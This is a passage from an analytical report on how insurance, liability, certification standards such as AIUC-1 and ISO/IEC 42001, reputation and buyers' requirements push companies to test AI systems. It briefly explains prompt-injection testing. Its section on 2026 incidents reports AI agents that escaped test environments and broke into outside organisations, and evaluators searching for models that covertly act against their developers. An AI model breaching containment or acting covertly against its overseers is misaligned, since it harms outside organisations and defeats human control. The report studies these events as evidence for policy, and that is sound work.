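If a ladder maker uses a chatbot to write its assembly instructions and a customer falls because of a mistake in them, CG 40 47 would probably remove the claim from the maker's general policy, and CG 35 08 would probably remove it from a separate products policy. CG 40 48 would leave the customer's claim covered, but would exclude a claim from a competitor defamed in an advertisement the chatbot wrote. Courts have not yet tested how these exclusions apply. The outcome may depend on a few words, because an exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI output can apply to losses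 only loosely connected to that output.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer can file an exclusion with a state regulator without adding it to any policy, so the count reflects insurers' readiness to exclude AI rather than how many customers have lost cover. AIG, one of the insurers that can now use the Verisk forms, told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts such standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

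An exclusion can increase the demand for tests. The company bears the loss itself, so it again has the $100,000 incentive to test that it had before it bought insurance. But this works only if the company notices the exclusion and has enough assets to worry about the claim. Otherwise, the exclusion mainly makes victims less likely to get paid.

Brokers are resisting AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that it would recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer insisted. The Journal's story, carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, also reports that Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

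### Insurers that sell AI cover

Other insurers explicitly cover AI losses. The reinsurer Munich Re, which now owns the Hartford boiler company, insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million. In September 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, following a similar move by Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Testudo, a British start-up linked to the Lloyd's of London insurance market, and the cyber insurer Cowbell also offer AI cover.

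Armilla, the AI insurer that employs Wahl, joined the Lloyd's underwriter Chaucer in February 2026 to sell a package that covers AI failures and hacks separately. Armilla's part covers failures without a break-in, such as a chatbot giving a customer ruinous advice, while Chaucer's part pays if a hacker takes the chatbot offline. The limit on the AI cover is $25 million or more per organisation, and the package includes certification of the client's AI models (Chaucer and Armilla, 2026).

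These policies can also have gaps. Bloomberg Law found one that covers a model only if the client has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the client can't explain. A black-box exclusion, read strictly, could rule out most of what a company using a large language model would want to insure.

In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, over 90% of business leaders expressed a need for insurance tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These answers may overstate demand, because respondents did not have to buy anything.

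### What AIUC tests before it offers insurance

AIUC has the most detailed public process for linking a test to an insurance policy. Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, founded it with Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of the AI evaluator METR, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. Its standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company and AIUC customer, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls in the standard, with 65 of the controls mandatory.

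In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) describes how an AI agent is certified against the standard. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC approved to audit against it. AIUC and the client first agree which agent to examine, then look for gaps in its safeguards. AIUC helps the client close the gaps and runs technical tests on the agent. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sigman says this takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts a year, but the client must pass further technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

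ElevenLabs went through this process and in February 2026 became the first company with a policy based on the standard. It covers losses such as a voice agent giving a customer incorrect information. Before granting cover, AIUC ran more than 5,000 simulations modelled on known failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) calls the results an "empirical risk profile" for insurers, though it doesn't publish the scores. Mindgard, which sells such testing itself, points out in *AIUC-1 Explained* that the simulations include many variations of the same attacks.

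#### From a test score to a price

A simulation measures how often an agent fails under attack. To turn that into a price, the insurer also needs to know how often attacks happen and what each failure costs. A simple version of the calculation is

expected loss = N × a × f × s,

where N is the number of conversations a year, a is the share that resemble the test scenarios, f is the failure rate in the test, and s is the average cost of a failure. With a million conversations, of which 0.1% resemble the scenarios, a 1% failure rate and an average cost of $5,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. If customers turn out to attempt such things ten times as often, it is $500,000 with exactly the same test score.

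Trout and colleagues propose using evaluation scores in place of the claims history insurers normally use, adjusting the scores for the system's safeguards and the sector it works in. They also want model providers to share data on how clients use their systems, which would help insurers estimate N and a. The test supplies only f, but without it the insurer would have to guess f as well.

#### What the standard asks about outsiders

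*What is AIUC-1*, by the compliance firm CompliancePoint, lists controls that require outside testers to check the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, hallucinations, out-of-scope answers and unauthorised use of its tools. For example, a tester might try to persuade a refund agent to pay out money it has no authority to give. The tests mostly cover failures that would hurt the client's own customers.

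The requirement for catastrophic misuse is much weaker. The client must "implement or document" guardrails, and the list includes no regular outside test. The same wording applies to misuse for cyberattacks. This is understandable for a company like ElevenLabs, whose agents answer phones for other businesses, because testing whether a language model can help someone build a weapon is a job for the developer that trained it. But it means the standard requires more testing for product accidents than for catastrophic misuse.

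#### Who checks the agent

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the client decides which agent to certify and picks its own auditor. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that follows. AIUC may lose a sale if it fails a client's agent. Its founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes claims.

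The strength of that reply depends on how much of the loss falls on AIUC. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says that a licensed insurer pays the claims, while AIUC earns a commission that may partly depend on them. For example, an agency might get 20% of a $1 million premium, plus a tenth of any remaining profit. A $10 million claim would then cost the insurer far more than it collected, while the agency would keep its $200,000 and lose a bonus of at most $80,000, although the insurer might stop working with it. An insurer that paid the claims itself would have a stronger reason to test carefully than such an agency. AIUC's real terms are not public.

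Some certified companies want the insurance partly to reassure outsiders. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes the coding company's certificate as aimed at corporate purchasing departments. Hindustan Times reports that insurers also sell specialist policies to the major AI companies as a way to reassure regulators and investors, and that the simulations behind these policies amount to a de facto audit.

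### Why the largest losses stay uninsured

An insurer can survive many separate claims more easily than one large event. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a given year, and collects $120 million a year in premiums. If the claims have unrelated causes, it can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million, and a year with more than twenty would be very rare. Now suppose all the companies use the same AI model, and the claims come from a single defect that has a 1% chance of appearing each year. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other, more than eighty years of premiums.

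Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one provider's model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. They advise insurers to exclude losses from upstream model failures for now. That may be prudent, but it also removes insurers' reason to test the models those deployments depend on.

Insurers also lack a history of claims. If 100 similar agents each ran for a year without a claim, the true chance of a claim could still be as high as 3% a year (at 95% confidence). To show that the chance is below 0.1%, an insurer would need about 3,000 claim-free years of operation, and the companies would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Trout and colleagues conclude that the usual approach of starting small and expanding as data accumulate won't work, because the length of tasks that agents can complete has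 been doubling about every four months.

As a result, policy limits are far below what a frontier developer might owe. Testudo's chief executive told the Journal that the largest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic was already using its own resources to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

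Anthropic made a similar point in the documents for its share offering, filed on 26 October 2026 according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In the passage that National Law Review quotes, the company warns that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have a legal reason to stress risks in such documents, since shareholders can sue over those left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert who says long lists of risks are common. The warning agrees with what the insurers say, though it is not an estimate. Anthropic would presumably have preferred to tell investors that it was fully covered.

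Low limits also weaken the demand for tests, because a limit caps an insurer's financial interest in safety, just as a company's assets cap the company's own interest. The test against a $5 billion harm, which was worth $50 million to society, would be worth at most $500,000 to an insurer with a $50 million limit.

### Does insurance reduce harm?

Insurance clearly helps victims get paid, but whether it also prevents accidents has long been debated. Lawyers call the idea that it does "regulation by insurance". The idea rests on three claims: insurers can observe how careful policyholders are, they reward care through prices and conditions, and they gain when losses fall. All three must hold strongly enough to outweigh moral hazard.

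#### Observing care

A boiler inspector could observe fairly directly how careful an owner was. This is harder for an AI insurer, because a company can change the model, its instructions or its tools the day after a test. Quarterly testing helps, and Trout and colleagues would like insurers to move towards continuous monitoring. To cover a frontier developer, an insurer would also need to observe what happens inside the company, since some of the worst accidents could happen before a model is released.

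Policyholders may also hide what they know. David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could in some cases refuse to cover executives over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. He thinks this would strengthen the industry's voluntary safety agreement. It could also make executives prefer that staff not report such problems.

#### Rewarding care

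Competition can undermine the second claim. In the earlier example, the careful insurer's customer pays $120,000 for the policy and $60,000 for the test, or $180,000 in total. A rival could offer the same cover for $170,000 with no test. The rival can expect to lose $30,000 a year on each customer, because each customer's expected claims are $200,000. But with ten such customers it has an 82% chance of having no claims in a given year, in which case it will look very profitable. For rarer accidents, an insurer could underprice the risk for decades before anyone found out.

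Marsh's threat to take clients elsewhere is an example of this pressure. The threat was about exclusions rather than tests, but a broker could make the same threat to an insurer whose tests were slow or expensive. Rival insurers can also copy a better test without sharing its cost, as rival AI developers can.

#### Gaining from fewer losses

Once an insurer has sold a policy, every claim it avoids adds to its profit. Its long-term interest in preventing accidents is less clear. If accidents halve and competition halves premiums too, an insurer that keeps 5% of premiums as profit will earn half as much from the same customers. Trout and colleagues reply that cheaper insurance attracts more customers, and point to the insurers that founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the fire hazards of electricity. American car insurers later paid for crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory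 airbags.

An insurer can also reduce its payments without reducing harm, for instance by fighting claims or narrowing its coverage. It has no financial reason to prevent harm for which nobody can hold its client liable. Trout accepts in his paper on insurance for frontier developers that regulation by insurance can extend only as far as liability does. Such regulation does not cover deliberate wrongdoing by the client. Insurers also find it hard to control criminals who misuse an AI system, or to price the risk they pose.

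#### The record of cyber insurance

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out the sceptical case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout's summary of the sceptics, insurers have often failed to control moral hazard or to cooperate with one another. Some have underpriced risk to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to comply only superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

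Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent, because it also covers a fast-changing technology with correlated losses. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used it to argue in a 2025 paper that liability and insurance can improve AI safety only to a limited extent. Cyber insurers have long relied on annual questionnaires that clients fill in, and for about a decade neither side could be sure which hacks older policies covered. Lawyers also tended to discourage written reports after a hack, which damaged the fourth step of the loop because insurers learned less from the claims they paid.

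After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers raised their prices and began to require basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. They have also set up a shared body to pool data on incidents. But they learned to do this from a long series of medium-sized claims, and an insurer of catastrophic AI risk may have none to learn from before the first enormous one.

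### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout largely agrees that an ordinary insurance market would do little about catastrophic AI risk. But he argues that insurers reduce harm when other incentives are weak and the market has the right structure, and that governments could create those conditions. He sees little room for insurers to reduce product accidents, since customers already press companies to prevent them. He therefore proposes that the law require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, but not against routine claims.

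Compulsory cover could help most where a company is judgment-proof. The earlier firm with $1 billion in assets refused to pay $2 million for a test that would reduce the chance of a $5 billion harm. If it had to insure the full $5 billion, the test would cut expected claims by $7.5 million. An insurer that accurately priced the firm's precautions would lower the premium by that amount, and the firm would buy the test. The firm wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover other people's losses that it could never pay itself.

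Trout would like a single specialised insurer to cover the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. This answers several of the objections. An insurer without rivals can't lose customers to a laxer one, and it keeps the benefit of its own research. If one developer's accident raises every member's costs, the members have reason to watch one another. He would also bar pure captives, insurers that a company owns to insure only itself. A developer with a captive would only be setting aside its own money, and no outsider would need to examine its systems.

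A mutual has dangers too. Its members would include most of the people who understand the technology, and they might agree to go easy on one another or make it expensive for new competitors to enter. The members would also be competing for the same customers, so they would have reasons to keep secrets from an insurer that their rivals partly own. A mutual with only a few members also can't spread a very large loss widely.

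One of the three objections Trout addresses is that nobody can price the risk of frontier AI. He supports his view with case studies of how insurers have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Nuclear power is probably the closest to his proposal, since it has a few large operators, rare disasters and insurance pools. But a nuclear plant changes much more slowly than an AI model. An insurer could still do some good with a rough price if it charged noticeably less to companies that passed demanding tests.

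Another objection is that insurers might lobby to reduce developers' liability, which would leave victims worse off and give developers less reason to test. An insurer that has to pay for AI disasters can lower its costs this way or by pressing for stricter safety rules, as car insurers did with airbags. It will probably press for whichever is easier to get.

The last objection is that compulsory insurance might crowd out direct regulation, because legislators could treat the problem as solved. Trout does not compare insurance in detail with licensing or direct supervision, so we can't tell from his paper which would work better. He and his colleagues also accept that private insurers can't cover the largest risks. They think catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the private market but not exceed its capacity, and that governments would have to provide most of the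 cover beyond that. A government that promises to pay takes on the same moral hazard as any other insurer, and it would need its own reason to insist on tests.

Like Trout's employer, most of the insurers and brokers who helped write *Underwriting the Agent Economy* would gain from a law requiring developers to buy insurance. But the proposed single mutual for frontier developers would limit that gain by leaving commercial insurers a smaller share of the business.

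## Public failures, reputation and customers' purchasing requirements

A public AI failure can cost a company money even without a fine, a lawsuit or a higher insurance premium, because customers leave, staff resign or investors sell their shares. Business customers who have read about such failures may start asking every supplier for evidence that its AI is safe to use.

### When a failure costs a company its reputation

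A failure damages a company's reputation only if people see it, trace it to the company and respond by leaving. Let s be the chance that the failure becomes public, t the chance that people then trace it to the company, and M the profit the company loses when they leave. The expected loss from a failure is

s × t × M.

Suppose a failure would lose a software company $100 million in business if everyone knew the company was responsible. If the failure has a 50% chance of becoming public, and people then have a 40% chance of tracing it to the company, the expected loss per failure is $20 million. A test that cuts the chance of the failure from 10% to 5% is therefore worth $1 million to the company. It would be worth $5 million if the failure were certain to become public and be traced to the company.

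Companies seldom disclose their own failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Exposure therefore depends mostly on journalists, researchers and victims. It seems to change behaviour in some cases. The paper cites evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings, and that AI developers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public.

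#### Cruise and Deloitte

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, met all three conditions. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. The crash happened on a public street, and the car was clearly Cruise's. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting how safe its cars were.

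Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide and, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Its chief executive resigned. The company hired a law firm and outside engineers to investigate, and published their findings. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The Cruise case shows that an accident can ruin a company even when the person hurt is not a customer. Cruise was vulnerable mainly because California could withdraw a permit it needed and General Motors was already losing billions of dollars on the business. A passenger boycott did little of the damage. A profitable company that needed no permit might have survived the same accident.

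Deloitte Australia's failure was equally public and easy to trace. The Australian government had paid it about A$440,000 for an assurance review of a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients. After the report came out in 2025, a university researcher noticed that it cited works that did not exist. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI, and removed an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. In October Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the report said its recommendations still stood.

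There is little sign that other clients left. Deloitte's firms earn around US$70 billion a year worldwide. In the week of the refund, Deloitte announced that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to its 470,000 staff. After the refund, Deloitte had good reason to pay someone to check footnotes, which is cheap, but hardly any reason to commission expensive outside tests of its AI.

### What share prices show

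Most attempts to measure the cost of AI failures are event studies, which estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. Researchers predict what the share's return would have been without the news, usually from the movement of the whole market, and subtract this from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If a share that normally follows the market falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%, its abnormal return is −3%. Adding the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative effect.

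Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Inaccuracy hurt share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order fits the distinction between product and non-product accidents fairly well, since inaccuracy mainly puts off customers, while unfairness often harms people who did not choose the system.

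Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, reported a much larger estimate, an average abnormal return of −21.04%, from a much smaller sample of five American companies. One collapse can produce most of an average that size in so small a sample, so the figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary bank should expect. For example, if one share fell 85% and the other four fell 5% each, the average would be −21%.

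Studies of cyberattacks go back further and still disagree, which is another reason for caution. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Marechal, Celeny and colleagues examined incidents from 2012 to 2022. They adjusted for the fact that share prices swing more widely around such news and that companies' shares move together, both of which can make chance movements look like a real effect, and found no statistically significant market-wide effect. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, but the AI studies could also be mistaking chance movements for real effects.

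Investors may also react before anything goes wrong. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied American companies outside the technology industry around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to measure how well companies manage social risks. Over about two weeks, returns were 4 percentage points lower for companies with low ratings than for those with high ratings. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security had the strongest link with returns.

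If investors charge careless companies more for capital, those companies have a reason to improve before their first failure. In 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought low-rated, AI-exposed companies and bet against high-rated ones gained about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as investors' reward for bearing extra risk. Investors may instead have overreacted at first, in which case the careless companies paid little extra for capital.

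#### Harms that investors don't hear about

American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. If every harm that AI causes damaged the reputation of the company responsible, companies should mention most kinds of AI harm in their filings. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by using language models to sort incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and they checked samples against a human's classifications.

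Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Since ChatGPT's release, the share of incidents for which companies left out the risk has fallen from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But they still left it out for 96% of the harms to society since 2024.

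A filing shows what a company thinks investors should know, not what an incident cost. The databases also depend on press coverage, so they miss failures the press didn't report. Even so, the pattern is what the formula predicts. Harm to society is often hard to trace to one company, and the people harmed may not be its customers, so they can't switch to a competitor.

Fraud is an exception to the pattern for misuse. Companies failed to disclose the risk in 42% of cases. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the losses fall on the victims and rarely reach the company, partly because American law shields platforms from liability for what others post.

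### When one company's failure hurts its rivals

Customers and politicians can't always tell a careful AI company from a careless one, so after a serious accident they may lose trust in all of them. Suppose an accident at one of five developers would cost the industry $2 billion in profits: $800 million for the developer responsible and $300 million for each of the others. A $10 million test that cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $20 million to the industry but only $8 million to the developer, so the developer doesn't buy it, even though its rivals would gain if it did.

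Customers may instead blame only the developer responsible for an accident and move to its rivals. Because the rivals gain, the developer's loss may exceed the industry's, which gives the developer more reason to test.

There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. Durongkadej and colleagues found that incidents at their five companies coincided with a loss of 0.13% across the financial industry over three days. A $2 trillion industry loses $2.6 billion in a 0.13% fall, which is more than the $2.1 billion a $10 billion company loses in a 21% fall. But prices move by more than 0.13% in most weeks without any incident.

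Event studies can also understate this kind of damage. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) points out that AI news about one company can move the index that researchers use as a benchmark. If bad news pushes the company's share price down 6% and its industry index down 4%, a study that uses the index will attribute only 2 percentage points of the fall to the news. The understatement grows with the harm an accident does to the whole industry.

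Companies with a shared reputation can respond to a public failure by checking one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Six AI developers took a small step in the same direction in 2026, when they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

### What business customers ask for

A consumer who loses trust in a chatbot can stop using it, but a business can also ask for evidence before it buys. Large companies send their suppliers security questionnaires, which may contain hundreds of questions about passwords, backups and data storage. Many now add questions about AI, such as which model the product uses, whether the supplier trains models on customers' data and who tests the outputs. Suppliers usually fill in the forms themselves, so the answers are claims rather than test results.

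Contract terms can be more demanding. Besides audit rights and incident reports, the hospital buying the triage model could require notice before the maker changes the underlying language model. It could also withhold payment until the model reaches a set accuracy on the hospital's own patients. This last term is close to testing to learn, because the hospital chooses the cases and the maker can't get paid by filling in a form. But a buyer needs bargaining power to get such a term, and a small clinic that subscribes to a frontier developer's model will normally have to accept the developer's standard terms.

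Failures of AI agents have given buyers reasons to ask about testing and auditing. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 leaders for Sinch, which sells communications software. In the survey, 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent because of governance failures. Exposure of customers' data was the most common concern, and 16% named a lack of auditability. IT Brew's *AI enterprise deployment has governance, security concerns* reports a survey of over 400 IT leaders by Kore.ai, another software seller, in which 28% said they had lost customers after an agent failed. Both companies sell products that are supposed to prevent such failures, so they gain from alarming results.

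Certificates save work for both suppliers and customers. Suppose a supplier has 200 business customers, and each sends it a yearly questionnaire that takes 20 hours to answer. At $100 an hour, this costs the supplier $400,000 a year. If half the customers accept a certificate instead, and the certificate costs $100,000 a year, the supplier saves $100,000 a year after paying for it, so it would buy the certificate even if the certification audit found no faults.

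#### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, choose the controls it needs, keep records, run internal audits and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it explains why.

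An auditor certifying the maker of the triage model would read its policies, interview staff and sample its records. The auditor might check that the maker had set a target for accuracy, tested the model against it and responded when the model fell short. But the standard sets no accuracy target of its own and doesn't require the auditor to run the model. A maker whose model misses 5% of heart attacks and one whose model misses 20% could both hold the certificate, as long as each follows its own procedures. The maker also proposes which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer needs to check that they include the product it is buying.

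The certificate can still be useful. A company with no list of its AI systems and nobody in charge of them is unlikely to notice when one goes wrong, and an auditor can find these gaps without testing a model. Certifiers also normally return every year and repeat the full audit after three years.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers must use auditors who understand AI systems and their risks, and must allow enough audit time for the size and complexity of the client's AI work. The general rules already require impartiality and forbid certifiers from consulting on management systems. National accreditation services can use these requirements to decide which certifiers to approve, which should make it harder to sell a certificate after only a brief document review.

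### The incidents and pledges of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped the environment built to contain them and breached Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. Outside tests of models from Meta and Google led to similar breaches. Anthropic had held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025. An audit for that certificate can check whether a company has a process for managing contractors, but it isn't designed to establish that a particular test environment is sealed.

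OpenAI asked a contractor and two employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, to examine the Hugging Face breach, and the three published their findings in August. According to CNBC (2026), METR took no payment for the work. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models and pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea.

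On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the others. The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method.

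Two days later OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In November, the week California sued the company, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators' work will include looking for models that covertly act against their developers' intentions and checking whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour.

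The accord commits the companies to monitor their models' abilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which are risks that ordinary customers don't pay to examine. However, under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do. Similarly, under ISO/IEC 42001, a company with modest aims can pass by meeting them.

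### What the companies were responding to

Lost customers explain only part of this. In July, 75% of organisations surveyed by VentureBeat that deploy autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests but no human review, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The timing suggests that the breaches made buyers more cautious, although the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of company. The buyers who changed their minds had also lost confidence in automated tests, so they might want more human reviewers rather than more testing.

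Much of the caution predated the breaches. Das and Aryan (2026), in *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, cite a survey of 500 companies from earlier in the year in which almost 60% said that even their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks. Yet 98% of respondents to the Sinch survey were increasing their spending on AI. Customers seem to have given agents less freedom while continuing to pay for them, which puts only mild pressure on developers.

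Pressure from staff fits the timing of the September pledges better. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of developing AI irresponsibly. His post had over 164 million views, according to Das and Aryan. Amodei published his essay three days later, and CNBC links it to the departure of worried researchers. AI companies depend on a small number of people who are expensive to replace and can easily find work elsewhere, so the threat of resignations gives staff influence. But a company can also discipline its staff. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

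Fear of federal regulation was probably weak. On the day of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts the accord with a June order that had set up voluntary government scrutiny of new models before release (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). By that comparison, the White House was asking for less after the incidents than before.

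The states posed a greater threat of regulation. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* cites a survey from the spring in which about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced AI. In September the governor signed two laws on AI auditors, and OpenAI formally endorsed both the same day. A company that expects rules anyway may prefer to hire its own evaluators first and help shape what the law later requires. The accord's signatories acknowledged that their commitments might one day become law.

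OpenAI connected its agreements with the four evaluators to the accord. The California lawsuit may have affected the date of the announcement, but it can't have been the original reason for the agreements, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The evidence that share offerings were a motive is circumstantial. Anthropic filed to sell shares six weeks after Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI was also preparing for a listing. Neither company had a public share price that could fall after the breaches, but both would soon need to convince outside investors. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more AI incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and a listing would oblige it to tell investors about risks of this kind. An outside assessment would help it describe those risks and convince investors. However, a chief executive who wanted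 only to attract investors would be unlikely to call for slower development of his company's main product.

Staff pressure and public alarm therefore look like the most likely triggers, with government turning the pledges into commitments that have dates. Customers seem to have mattered less than either.

### Whether the demand will last

Public attention to a breach fades faster than the risk does. Suppose outside evaluators cost a developer $10 million a year and protect $40 million of its profits in the first year after a breach. If that amount halves every year as public interest fades, they protect only $5 million in the fourth year. The developer then has no financial reason to keep them, though its models may be far more capable by that time.

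The White House has tried to set deadlines while interest is high. After a meeting on 3 December, it announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies could appoint their auditors a month before the standards exist. They could also replace a demanding auditor with a cheaper one later and still comply with the accord.

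Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test to reassure the public without really trying to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when they test only to satisfy a law. New York's bias audits support his point, but voluntary audits done only to calm the public have the same weakness, and companies can stop them at any time.

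Purchasing requirements outlast news coverage. Once a bank has added a question about AI agents to its supplier questionnaire, the question stays until somebody decides to remove it, and no one gains much by doing so. Investors seem to expect steady demand for tests that help businesses choose products. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year, according to CNBC. Its tests help buyers find the model that does their work best, but are less likely to reveal whether a model would break into somebody else's network.

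### Failures during the tests themselves

Several of the 2026 breaches happened during tests that developers had commissioned of their own models. ITPro attributes incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular. A single contractor's mistake can therefore affect several developers at once.

Testing dangerous abilities is still likely to be worthwhile if the testers contain the model properly. Suppose the earlier test, which was worth $50 million to society for guarding against a $5 billion harm, also has a 0.1% chance of causing a $500 million breach. That risk adds an expected cost of $500,000. If careless containment raises the chance of a breach to 10%, the expected cost rises to $50 million, which cancels the test's benefit.

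A developer that thinks only about its reputation would worry more about a breach during a test than about the harm the test prevents, because the breach is easy to trace to the developer and the harm might never have become public. The developer could reduce its exposure by testing less, or by choosing milder tests that can't go wrong in an embarrassing way. It could also pay for better containment and ask its testers for evidence of their own security, as a bank asks its suppliers. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't require this of testers, because it covers firms that certify management systems, not firms that test what a model can do.

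## What commercial tests measure and what safety researchers want to know

Fines, lawsuits, insurance and supplier questionnaires all push companies to test for harms that somebody can trace to them, so the tests on sale tend to focus on those harms.

| Commercial test | Example | Who pays, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a task | Does a legal assistant find the right clause in a contract? | Developers and the firms that deploy their models, because errors lose customers |
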